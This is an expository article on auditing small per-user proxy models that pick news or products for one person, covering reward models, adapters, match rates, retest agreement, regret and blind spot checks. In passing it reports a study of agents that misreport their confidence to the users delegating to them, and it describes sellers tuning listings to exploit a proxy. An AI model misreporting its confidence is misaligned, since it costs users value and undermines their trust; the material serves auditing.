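# Auditing small proxy models that make choices on behalf of individual users

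## What a personal proxy is and what an audit must check

A personal proxy is a small model, or a small per-user part of a larger model, that chooses among options on behalf of one person. The options come from another source, such as a text generator, a news feed, or a set of sellers. Auditing a proxy means finding out whether its choices serve that person or serve something else and only look right most of the time.

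Ana, an invented user, reads the news on her phone and buys most household goods online. Every morning a news platform offers her forty articles, and her proxy passes on five. When she needs a kettle or a bicycle lamp, sellers send in listings and the proxy passes on one or two. The platform and the sellers are the *generators*. The *menu* is the set of options on one occasion, such as the forty articles or the kettle listings. Ana follows her city's politics closely, has little patience for celebrity news, and prefers a durable kettle to a handsome one. The proxy must infer these preferences from *signals*, the recorded traces of what she wants: clicks, ratings, purchases, and any instructions she types.

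Sato (2026) points out in *AgentRecommender* that platforms tune their own recommenders to predict purchases or watch time. A product that merely looks good can do well on the first measure, and a video that keeps dragging out its ending can do well on the second. Sato proposes a recommender that the user runs on top of whatever the platform shows. In one experiment, the goal was a list of ten films, five from before 1990 and five later, for each of 100 users in a film-rating dataset. The simulated platform's own lists never met it. Neither did iAgent, an earlier user-side tool that reorders the platform's list and cannot add to it. Sato's version opens the pages of eight films in turn and gathers the suggestions there, and it met the goal 68% of the time. A proxy can therefore choose flawlessly from a bad menu and still serve Ana badly, which an audit that looks only at the picks will miss.

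### Three ways to build a proxy

The simplest proxy is a page of text plus a small general model that reads it. The page might say that Ana follows city politics, skips celebrity news and buys for durability. On each occasion the model receives the page and the menu and returns a pick. *SteerEval* (2026) gives the background on recommenders of this type. A language model usually writes the profile from the person's history, and the results are about as accurate as those of older systems, sometimes more so. The main attraction is that the person can read the profile. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), which tries the approach with open models of seven billion parameters, describes the edits a user can make, such as deleting a wrongly inferred dislike or adding an interest in horror films. Being able to read the profile doesn't show the user whether the model acts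 on those edits.

A profile also takes up room in the model's input on every request. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) note that longer inputs slow the response and tend to lower its quality, and that small models benefit less from examples in their input than large ones do.

The second construction avoids this by putting Ana into the weights. The usual tool is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the shared model frozen and adds a small correction to some of its weight matrices:

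W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here W is the frozen matrix, B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W, r is their narrow dimension (the rank), and α sets the size of the correction. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and r is 4, B and A together hold 8,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. The system in *Small Is Enough* (2026) rewrites AI-edited text in a user's own style, and these adapter numbers are the only parameters it trains and stores for each user.

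*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, May 2025), a guide to personalization methods from the Center for Democracy & Technology, described fine-tuning on a single person's account as only "conceivable". Most fine-tuning then served whole domains or groups of users. The obstacle on a phone is memory. High-end phones have 12 to 16 gigabytes in total, the weights of one typical on-device model take up 3.2 gigabytes, and training a model needs far more memory than running it. Augenstein and colleagues at Google avoid this problem with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. They train it once, off the phone, on data from many users. On Ana's phone, it would then take some examples of her writing as input and produce her adapter with no training step. They tested it on models of one and two billion parameters, with three writing tasks. On two of the tasks,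 product reviews and Reddit posts, overlap with the user's real text improved for more than three quarters of users in almost every configuration. These results are about writing like a user, which is a different skill from making choices for one.

An adapter fitted to one user, such as Ana, may consist largely of what she shares with everyone. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) looked for directions of change that recur across adapters fitted separately to different users. Thirty-two directions learned from one group of users, 0.8% of the available dimensions, accounted for between 54.1% and 67.9% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions accounted for 0.78%. Their own system stores eight numbers per user, while the private adapters they compared it with hold 4.19 million. Some of what an adapter learns is still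 personal, since corrections inferred from a user's own history carried over to that user's new requests better than corrections inferred from someone else's.

The third construction gives every option a number. A *reward model* assigns an option a the score r(a), meant to predict how strongly people, or one person, would prefer it. Learning scores from choices requires a rule that connects the two, and the standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

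P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Two options with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every option doesn't change it. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

With a single r for everybody, opposite tastes cancel. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the case of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. The two answers end up with nearly equal scores, which suits neither user. The per-user version splits the score in two:

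r_Ana(a) = s(a) + p_Ana(a)

The first term is shared by all users and the second is Ana's own. Suppose a is a profile of a film star and b is a report on the city's water budget, with shared scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, so a reader we know nothing else about picks the profile with probability 0.73. Ana's personal terms are −0.6 for the profile and +1.2 for the report, which bring her totals to 0.9 and 1.7. The probability that she picks the profile drops to 0.31, so the proxy passes the report on to her.

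Suppose Ana is new and has made only a few choices. Fitting procedures commonly keep the personal terms close to zero until evidence builds up, because otherwise two stray clicks would change them sharply. If the terms have moved halfway to the values that reflect Ana's taste, to −0.3 and +0.6, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1. The film star still wins, with probability 0.52, so the model makes everyone else's pick instead of Ana's.

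Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, built a model of this form for pictures. Each image gets scores on 50 visual dimensions, and each user gets 50 weights, each the sum of a common part and a personal deviation. The fitting procedure penalizes large deviations. The method predicted roughly 77% of held-out choices across 631 real users. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used only ten weights per person, each with a plain-language label such as "emotional depth", and fitted them to twenty choices. Their method also turns the inferred weights into sentences that the person can correct, so the boundary between a written profile and a reward model is not sharp.

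### Why a small selector, and what it is for

Cost is the obvious attraction. Eight or ten numbers per person take almost no storage, and a model of one or two billion parameters can answer on the phone itself. Privacy is another. Sampson and Bogen observe that nearly every method of personalization, beyond the user typing details into a prompt, involves storing and analysing data about that user, so it matters a good deal whether this happens on Ana's device or on a company's servers. (The shared part of the model still has to come from somewhere. Augenstein and colleagues want real users' data for it, with privacy protections.)

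For an auditor, the third attraction is probably the largest. The proxy is a single component between Ana and everything competing for her attention. Even if outsiders can't examine the news platform's model, an auditor can give the proxy any menu and record what it picks, as often as needed. How much an auditor can learn by inspecting the proxy's internals depends on which of the three constructions it uses. Ten labelled weights are readable. A profile is also readable, but it doesn't show how the model uses it. An adapter is a few thousand or a few million unlabelled numbers.

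*Guardian Angels*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026), proposes a "guardian angel", a language model that emulates a single user's personality, values and preferences, does work on the user's behalf and screens incoming messages for manipulation. Branwen aims to reduce the principal-agent problem, in which whoever acts for you has interests of their own, by making the agent as much like the principal as possible. The system should amplify the user and never replace the user for someone else's benefit. It should put no pressure on the user that does not derive from the user's own aims. It should also help the user develop ideals and a personality worth emulating, whereas an averaged model would let both go stale.

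The proposal treats engagement as a drawback. Whenever the system takes up the user's attention, it is either asking a question it should already be able to answer or has failed to handle some piece of work. The number of questions should start high and fall to a few hard ones a day, but not to zero, because Branwen considers a system that never asks miscalibrated at best. Public benchmarks can't measure any of this, so the only meaningful evaluation follows a single user over a long period, with measures such as how often the user endorses the output and the regret per query.

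Branwen's essay does not advocate small models. It calls local models a dangerous temptation and sets a target cost of more than $1,000 a month. Its standard for output is also hard to audit, because the user should be able to say "that is what I would have said—but better". If the proxy may improve on Ana's choices, a pick that differs from hers could be a mistake or an improvement, and only Ana can say which.

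People are already delegating this kind of work. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Both Dots and Meta's rival agent can reach a user's emails, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). These agents run on large models, which in the case of Dots is GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026). They are therefore evidence of demand for delegation, but not much evidence of how a small selector behaves.

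### What else could explain good picks

Suppose that after a month Ana is pleased because she wanted most of the five articles the proxy chose each morning. The proxy may have captured her taste, but at least five other explanations fit the same results.

A proxy can look accurate just by predicting what most people would choose. If Ana agrees with most readers on four menus out of five, a proxy that follows the majority and uses no information about her will be right four times out of five. Augenstein and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own method, which relies on new users resembling those in its training data and would underserve an "iconoclastic" user. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of models that impersonate specific people, targets the same failure, where a model matches a population but misses the person. It cites an earlier test in which imitations of one volunteer's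 private messages did far better with strangers than with the volunteer's acquaintances. A result in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) may reflect the same problem. The benchmark uses pairs of answers that differ in whether they meet one user's particular needs, and the best model picked the right answer up to 75.94% of the time without any profile of the user in its input.

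**Engagement.** Clicks are the most plentiful signal, but a proxy fitted to them will predict clicks, including Ana's late-night clicks on the film-star profile. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the general difficulty the "inversion problem": a choice reflects habit, impulse and circumstance as well as preference, and these can't be told apart from the record. An audit can easily repeat the error of treating clicks as preferences. If the auditor scores the proxy against Ana's click history, a proxy that feeds her impulses will score very well.

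**The model's own leanings.** Ana's profile contains nothing about kettle brands, so the general model that reads it will choose using preferences it learned in training. Reward models can have leanings of their own too. A language model named the ten dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, and they acknowledge that its biases may have carried over. Even benign leanings can mislead an auditor. *Work Agents* (2026) separates the quality of a piece of work from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgment the work represents. A proxy that favours well-sourced articles may please Ana because such articles are good, but it would please her neighbour just as much, so her approval doesn't show that the proxy represents her judgment.

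A proxy can become outdated as its user changes. Ana cycled for two years and gave it up in the spring because of a bad knee, but her proxy still chooses tyre reviews. Adapters like those Augenstein and colleagues describe are made once or infrequently, and *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) notes that the main work on efficient adapters did not examine stability over time. Replaying last year's choices will not expose the problem, because the proxy fits those choices as well as ever.

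**Options written to score well.** Here the fault lies in the options the proxy is given. Bai and colleagues show a harmless version of how this works. After fitting a reward model to a user, they adjust an image generator's starting noise step by step to raise the model's score, and the resulting images beat the unpersonalized generator's 63% of the time. A seller with enough access to Ana's proxy could revise a kettle listing in the same way, raising its score with each revision without changing the kettle.

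Several of these can be true at once, and on an ordinary menu they mostly predict the same pick as real fidelity to Ana does, so adding more ordinary menus does not help much. A menu is more useful when the predictions differ, as with the film star against the water budget, where a proxy that follows majority taste and a proxy that fits Ana must choose differently.

### How little anyone has tested directly

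Very few studies test a small per-user model with the person it is supposed to fit. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports figures for language-model personalization in general. Among papers at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics with "personalized" or "personalization" in the title, 31 introduced a new method or evaluation. Of those 31, 14 relied mainly on synthetic data. Eighteen used a language model as a judge, and only ten of those checked whether the judge was reliable. Two ran online studies in which real users supplied the inputs and rated the outputs.

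Synthetic users also seem easier than real ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) draws on 550 conversations from 50 real people. Human judges found problems with an additional 22% of the user facts that models extracted from these conversations, compared with facts extracted from synthetic conversations.

The experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues come closest to a direct test. About 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and another 449 chose between films, twenty choices each, and the researchers fitted a ten-weight model to each participant. Using ten meaningful dimensions instead of ten random ones raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Some participants could also affirm or remove the model's inferences about them as they went along. For films, this did not detectably change accuracy (−0.7 points),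 yet participants clearly preferred the resulting profiles. This finding weakens the case for any audit that only asks Ana whether the profile sounds like her, and for Branwen's reliance on endorsement.

Even this test does not rule out most of the rival explanations. The sessions lasted ten to fifteen minutes, so nobody's taste had time to change, and no seller was rewriting the options. The main comparisons were with random dimensions and with the same model without the feedback, not with a chooser that picks what most participants picked.

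Most of the remaining evidence comes from related systems, such as recommender feeds, shopping assistants and language models that imitate survey respondents. The last group, often called digital twins, has the richest data on individuals, in one case more than 500 answers per person. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) observes that benchmarks for these models mainly measure how well they predict held-out responses or reproduce patterns of behaviour. Ana's proxy must also choose from menus written by parties with a stake in its choice.

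## Measuring how often the proxy chooses as the person would

The simplest audit gives Ana and her proxy the same menus and measures the *match rate*, the share of menus on which they pick the same option. The proxy's maker must not have used these menus to fit it, because otherwise the proxy could score well just by storing Ana's answers. When Ana picks several things at once, such as five articles out of forty, the score can be the share of her five that the proxy also picked. A proxy that picked five articles at random would score 12.5% on average.

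A match rate means little until we know what rate random choice would produce, which is 50% on menus of two options. The match rate also depends on how hard the menus are. If one kettle in each pair is cheaper, sturdier and better reviewed, almost any proxy will choose the same kettle as the user. An auditor who adds more such pairs raises the match rate without changing the proxy.

Statisticians correct for chance with a measure called kappa:

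κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed match rate, and p_e is the match rate we would expect if Ana and the proxy each kept their overall habits but chose independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than p_e. In an example from *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), language models judging pairs of answers agreed 78% of the time, but kappa was only 0.39, which implies that they would have agreed roughly 64% of the time by chance.

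Kappa can also correct too much. Suppose every menu pairs a politics article with something else, and Ana takes the politics article 80% of the time. A proxy that always takes it has a match rate of 80% and an expected rate of 80%, so its kappa is zero, although it has learned the most important fact about her reading. A second proxy takes politics on 80% of menus and also matches her on 80%. Its expected rate is 68% and its kappa 0.375, yet it disagrees with Ana exactly as often. Kappa treats steady habits as luck, and steady habits are much of what a personal proxy ought to learn. (Whether a habit is Ana's own or nearly everyone's takes a different comparison, with a chooser that follows the majority.)

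### How often people agree with themselves

Even Ana wouldn't always make the same choice if asked twice. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 142 people who chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice, about two weeks apart. On average, they reversed about 29% of their choices. Earlier studies found reversal rates between 20% and 30%, and close to half for some tasks.

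*Retest agreement*, the share of choices a person repeats, varies widely by subject. In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), most participants answered two questions about snacks the same way ten times out of ten. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of assistant replies to their own questions, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. An auditor therefore can't apply a retest figure from one subject to another.

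Many studies divide the match rate by retest agreement. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 is usually taken to mean that the model predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own answers two weeks later do. Dividing this way makes sense because, as *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) argues, prediction error mixes a model's faults with noise that no model could predict, so accuracy can only be interpreted by comparing it with the best achievable accuracy.

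But retest agreement isn't the best achievable accuracy. Suppose Ana, offered the same two kinds of article again and again, picks her favourite 90% of the time. She repeats herself when she picks the favourite twice or the other one twice:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose Ana picks her favourite of two articles 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Her choices on two occasions then agree 82% of the time. A proxy that always picks her favourite matches her 90% of the time, so dividing its match rate by her retest rate gives a score of 0.90 / 0.82, or 110%. The score exceeds 100% because the retest compares two choices that vary, while the match rate compares a choice that varies with one that doesn't. If q is the chance that she picks her favourite, this proxy's score is q / (q² + (1 − q)²), which peaks at 121% when q is about 0.71. A proxy that copied Ana's variation, picking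 the other article at random one time in ten, would agree with her only 82% of the time and score exactly 100%.

In the lottery data, people repeated 71% of their choices. If the probability q of choosing the favourite were the same for every pair, it would be 0.82, and a proxy that always picked the favourite would match 82% of choices and score 116%. But people could also repeat 71% of their choices if they were certain about 42% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 58%. In that case, no proxy could match them more than 71% of the time. Two rounds of answers from one person aren't enough to distinguish these cases, but repeating each menu several times could be.

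*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) notes that a person may choose differently in identical situations by mistake, or because they like to randomize. If Ana reads about film one morning in ten because she enjoys a change, the proxy that scores 110% by never choosing film has removed variety she wanted.

So an audit needs to report the ratio alongside the numbers used to calculate it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, recommends reporting a human-versus-human ceiling and three to five simple statistical baselines with any score. This takes almost no extra work and lets readers spot a weak model that they could miss from the ratio alone.

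### Confidence and cost

A match rate treats every pick as equally confident and every mistake as equally bad. Two other measures relax this.

*Calibration* is how closely a proxy's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The reward model described earlier put the probability that Ana would prefer the water-budget report at 0.69. If the proxy is well calibrated, she will agree with about 69 of every 100 picks it makes at that confidence. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the pick is right, 0 if it is wrong), averaged over menus. A pick made at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

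Calibration matters most if the proxy is to decide for itself when to ask Ana. It says little about skill, however. A proxy that gives 74% on every menu and matches her on 74% of them is perfectly calibrated, and Ana still has no idea which picks to look at. Nor should an auditor accept the stated confidence as evidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models agents that misreport confidence to the user who decides whether to delegate, and measures the user's loss as a share of what an honest agent would have gained for them:

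loss = 100 × (W_honest − W_actual) / (W_honest − W_alone)

Each W is the user's payoff. If Ana gets 50 by choosing for herself, 70 with an honest proxy and 60 with this one, her loss is 50%. If the loss were above 100%, she would do better without the proxy. A sceptical user who knows how the agents misreport can recover part of the loss. No user can recover the rest, because the misreporting has destroyed the information.

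*Regret* is how much the person loses by a wrong pick:

regret = u(best option on the menu) − u(option the proxy picked)

where u is what an option is worth to her. Imagine two proxies that each make 100 purchases for Ana. One differs from her on 26 of them, at a cost of a dollar each, and the other on only 4, at $40 each. The match rates are 74% and 96%, but the total regrets are $26 and $160.

*Retain or Consolidate?* (2026), a paper on how language agents manage their memory, restates a standard bound that applies here too. If no estimate of an option's worth is off by more than ε, the option with the highest estimate is worth at most 2ε less than the best one. This is because the best option is worth at most ε more than its estimate, and the picked option has an estimate at least as high and is worth at most ε less than its own estimate. If the estimates are within $3, Ana loses at most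 $6 on a kettle. The guarantee requires every error to stay within ε, and that fails when a seller has gone looking for a listing that the model overrates.

The hard part of measuring regret is estimating u. An auditor who takes it from the proxy's own reward model will always find zero regret, since the proxy picks whatever that model scores highest. The values have to come from Ana. The auditor could ask what she would pay to swap one kettle for the other, for instance, though her answers vary too. Regret also doesn't show whether every option on the menu is bad.

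### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of ways to tell a proxy what you want. The 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view and at least a minute to write, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Next, they decided whether an agent should get their choices or their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, which served as the standard for judging the agent's choices.

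For each person, the researchers ran two agents on the language model Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the 13 earlier choices and the other saw only the written prompt. A random draw decided whether a participant's bonus came from their own picks, one of the two agents, or the agent they had delegated to, so vague instructions could cost them money.

| What the prediction was based on | Match rate on the new choices |
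|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A textbook model of risk aversion fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The choices scored three points higher than the prompt, a small but statistically reliable difference. Two choices were enough to match a prompt if they came from the harder pairs. In the last row, a standard formula from economics, fitted to each person, did as well as a frontier language model, which is encouraging for small proxies.

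Match rates depended heavily on the menu, which the averages don't show. On easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better or worth much more on average, agents working from choices matched people 99% of the time and agents working from prompts 95%. On hard pairs, the rates were 69% and 66%. Mistakes on easy pairs tend to lose the most value, and the prompt-based agents made about five times as many of them, so comparing the agents by regret might favour the choice-based ones more than comparing match rates does.

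Ellis and Huang conclude that agents given people's written prompts do worse than agents shown their choices because people struggle to put their preferences into words. People wrote 239 characters on average and often used words like "highest" and "chance". Given the same 13 choices and the same instructions, Claude wrote 1,546 characters and used "expected" and "value" far more. Agents that read Claude's prompts did about as well as agents that saw the choices, so a written prompt can contain the information needed. But Claude was summarizing the choices, so this doesn't show that the participants could have said the same things about themselves. The other evidence is weaker. The gap was smaller for people whose prompts resembled Claude's, but resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation. When GPT-5.4 both wrote and read the prompts, the match rate was 71%, no better than with the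 prompts people wrote.

Prompts predicted better for 28% of participants, choices predicted better for 46%, and the two tied for the rest. This split is weak evidence that prompts suit some people better, because the two agents disagreed on only about three of 13 pairs. If choices had the same small advantage for every participant, chance would still make choices better for about 48% and prompts better for 30%, with 22% tied.

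A more reliable pattern involves a well-known reversal in how people choose between risks. Someone may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one but, when both chances are cut to a quarter, prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. This switch violates standard expected utility theory. For the 25% of participants who showed no such reversals, prompts did not have a significantly lower match rate than choices. With each additional reversal, up to four, the match rate fell by 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 points for choices. The gap was also smaller for people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI. Prompts seem to suit people whose choices follow a rule they could state.

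People were poor judges of which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% delegated to the agent that did better for them, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.133). Luck also affects this result, since with 13 choices even someone who knew which agent was better in the long run would often look wrong. But handing over the choices every time would have been right in 62% of the untied cases, so the participants' own judgment did worse than a fixed rule. Those who delegated to the prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse.

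How a proxy weighs a written profile against a history of choices depends on the underlying model. When the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries, an agent given both followed the prompt 67% of the time with Claude and 49% with GPT-5.4. Based on average match rates, the choices were the better guide in about 57% of Claude's conflicts.

Lotteries consist of a few numbers, the models were large, and each session lasted about half an hour. News articles and kettles have many more features, so an instruction can omit more of a person's preferences, but two choices also leave more of those preferences undetermined.

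### Language-model copies of survey respondents

Survey researchers have run much larger tests on digital twins, which predict a person's answers to new questions from a long record of that person's earlier answers. Twins resemble a proxy that reads a written profile, but they mostly answer questions about attitudes and rarely choose from a menu.

The best-known result comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, they interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each and surveyed them twice, two weeks apart. The original study is usually quoted as finding that AI copies built from the interviews reproduced answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running attitude survey, 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*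 gives a figure of 86% for copies that also had the surveys. The researchers have since rerun the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. Given both interviews and surveys, the model matched 72.8% of people's answers, while the people themselves repeated 79.5%, a ratio of 92%. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale. Three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations after the original study.

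What participants said about their lives and attitudes predicted their further statements well but poorly predicted their choices in economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The result for choices matters most for a proxy. Interviews and surveys did not help the copies predict these choices, since their average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 with the full record and 0.27 with demographics alone. People's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average.

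Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public dataset from 2,058 people who answered 500 questions over several weeks and then repeated some of them. Their twins reached an accuracy of 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the people's own retest figure of 81.7%. The definition of accuracy does much of the work here. For a yes-or-no question an answer is right or wrong, but on a scale it earns partial credit:

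accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

Random guesses score 59.2% under this rule, which is 72% of the retest figure. The twins covered 56% of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency. The same data put the twins at 88% of the retest figure, which makes them seem much closer to copies.

Partial credit also hides whether a twin's predictions reflect anything specific to its person. Suppose people rate a kettle from 1 to 7, and equal numbers answer 4, 5 and 6. Predicting 5 for everybody is 89% accurate but doesn't show who likes the kettle. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a similar pattern when they brought the same participants back for 19 new studies. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person. Across participants, the correlation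 between a twin's answers and its person's answers averaged only 0.20.

Newer models haven't changed this much. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several on the tasks from the original dataset and reported accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations across people on a single question were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were within the range that random answers produce. Correlations across questions within one person were much higher. An auditor who has only Ana's data can compute only the within-person correlation, which can be high just because the proxy predicts the options that people in general like.

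*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* used 12 experiments from the same dataset to test whether simulated answers could at least save some of the work of asking people. It removed the average effect of each experimental condition and checked whether the twins still predicted who would answer above or below the average for their condition. The median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the 12 were below 0.10. In one experiment on how wording affects choices, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but the correlation was 0.003.

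Even an unlimited number of simulated answers can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most the square of their correlation with real answers. The highest correlation in any experiment was 0.26, which would at best make 100 real answers as informative as about 107. Making up for a 10% shortage of participants requires a correlation of about 0.32. The twins did not make up the shortfall in any of the 12 experiments, with 500 attempts on each. An auditor who has too few real choices from Ana therefore has no good reason to expect simulated ones to fill the gap.

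### How many choices one user has to make

Too few real choices is the normal situation. The 95% margin of error on a match rate m, measured on n independent menus, is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

For m = 0.74 and n = 13, the margin of error is 0.24, so a single user with that score could have a true match rate anywhere from about 50% to 98%. The formula is crude for such small samples. A better one gives a range of 50% to 92% for 10 matches out of 13. An agent that has no information about Ana but matches her 65% of the time in the long run would get at least 10 out of 13 in about 28% of audits.

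An auditor needs about 296 choices to bring the margin down to 5 points. At one a day, collecting them would take nearly ten months, and Ana's preferences may change in that time, for example if she gives up cycling. Finding out whether choices or a prompt works better for her takes even more data. If the two versions of her proxy disagree on a quarter of menus and differ by three points, as in the lottery experiment, the auditor needs more than 1,000 menus to bring the margin down to the size of the difference. Ellis and Huang could detect a three-point difference because they had 267 people and some 3,500 choices. An auditor can therefore say quite precisely how well a product serves its users on average long before having enough data to say much about Ana.

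The retest rate, which is how often people repeat their own earlier choices, also has to be measured on enough comparisons. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, close to the 73.9% retest rate. But the retest rate comes from 46 comparisons and is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so we can't tell how close the model is to the ceiling set by people's own consistency.

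Several shortcuts are possible, but each has a drawback. Ana could mark all forty articles in one morning, but her choices would be influenced by the same news and mood, so they would give less information than forty independent choices would. A language model could judge in her place, but in the same study a judge with access to the user's stored memories agreed with real users on only 59.6% of strong preferences, and automatic judges favoured personalized replies much more often than users did. An auditor could also pool Ana's results with those of other users to make the estimate more stable, but this pulls her score toward the average, and the effect is strongest for a person whose proxy is failing while everyone else's works.

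Asking for less precision helps. An auditor can tell from thirteen menus that a proxy is hopeless. With forty or fifty, the auditor can tell whether it is wrong on half of the menus Ana cares about, if they choose menus on which a wrong pick would leave her worse off.

### Why spot checks must be blind

A *spot check* is a choice that Ana makes without seeing the proxy's pick. Showing her the pick and asking whether she agrees is quicker, but it can inflate the measured match rate. Suppose the true rate is 74%, and Ana accepts half of the picks she would otherwise have rejected. The measured rate would then be 87%, even though the proxy hasn't changed.

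Ana's approval also covers only the articles she sees. If she likes all five articles the proxy selected, she still hasn't judged the other thirty-five, which may include the one she would have wanted most. In a proper check, Ana and the proxy choose from the same articles, either all forty or a random subset.

People who know about the test may choose differently even when they can't see the proxy's pick. Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that their last 13 choices would be used to grade the agents. They worried that participants would otherwise choose in line with their own prompts or earlier picks to make the agents look accurate, instead of choosing what they preferred. Ana will know that somebody is auditing her proxy, but she doesn't need to see her running score or her written profile while she chooses.

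Retests also need care, because Ana may remember what she picked last time and repeat it to be consistent. That would raise her retest agreement and make the proxy look worse by comparison. In the experiment that Kovalenko and colleagues analysed, the second session came two weeks later, with the lotteries in reverse order.

A computer should choose in advance, at random, which menus to check. If Ana picks them herself, she will probably check on the mornings when the news disappoints her. She makes her choice before she sees the proxy's pick. The proxy's maker must keep her answer out of the training data, or the proxy will have trained on that menu before the next audit.

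## Separating one person's taste from majority taste

Ana picks what most other readers pick on 70% of her menus. A proxy with no information about her can therefore score 70% by always choosing the popular option. This score is her *majority baseline*, and her proxy's match rate means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

Suppose two proxies each match Ana's choice on 76% of two-option menus. Proxy A matches her on 90% of the menus where she agrees with the majority and on 43% of the rest. Proxy B matches her on 76% of the menus in each group.

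| Chooser | Where Ana agrees with the majority (70% of menus) | Where she departs from it (30%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the popular option | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Proxy A | 90% | 43% | 76% |
| Proxy B | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Both proxies beat the majority baseline by six points. Out of every 100 menus, A gets 13 right that a feed of popular picks gets wrong, and gets 7 wrong that the feed gets right. For B, the figures are 23 and 17. Ana can find popular articles anywhere, so if she uses a proxy mainly to find things like the report on the water budget, B is the better one, which the overall match rate doesn't show.

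In real data, a personalized model can beat the majority by less than six points. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), 24 people judged the same 1,000 triplets of stimuli. A model fitted to the individual matched that person's responses 64.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the majority vote of the other 23 or so people and 60.9% for a version of the model with no individual differences. Personalization therefore seems to add 3.3 points over the non-personalized version, but only 1.7 over real votes. An auditor should use real votes where possible and exclude Ana's, since her vote would otherwise help decide the majority.

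### Why sparse data pulls a proxy towards the average

The fitting procedures described earlier, which hold back a new user's personal terms until evidence builds up, in effect mix what they learned from that person with what they know about everyone:

personal estimate = w × (estimate from Ana's choices) + (1 − w) × (population average)

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of taste across people, and V is the variance of the error in an estimate based on Ana's choices alone. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies this long-established formula to reward models. If the noise in each choice has variance σ², then V is roughly σ²/n after n choices, and w = n / (n + σ²/τ²). With no data, w is zero and the estimate is the average.

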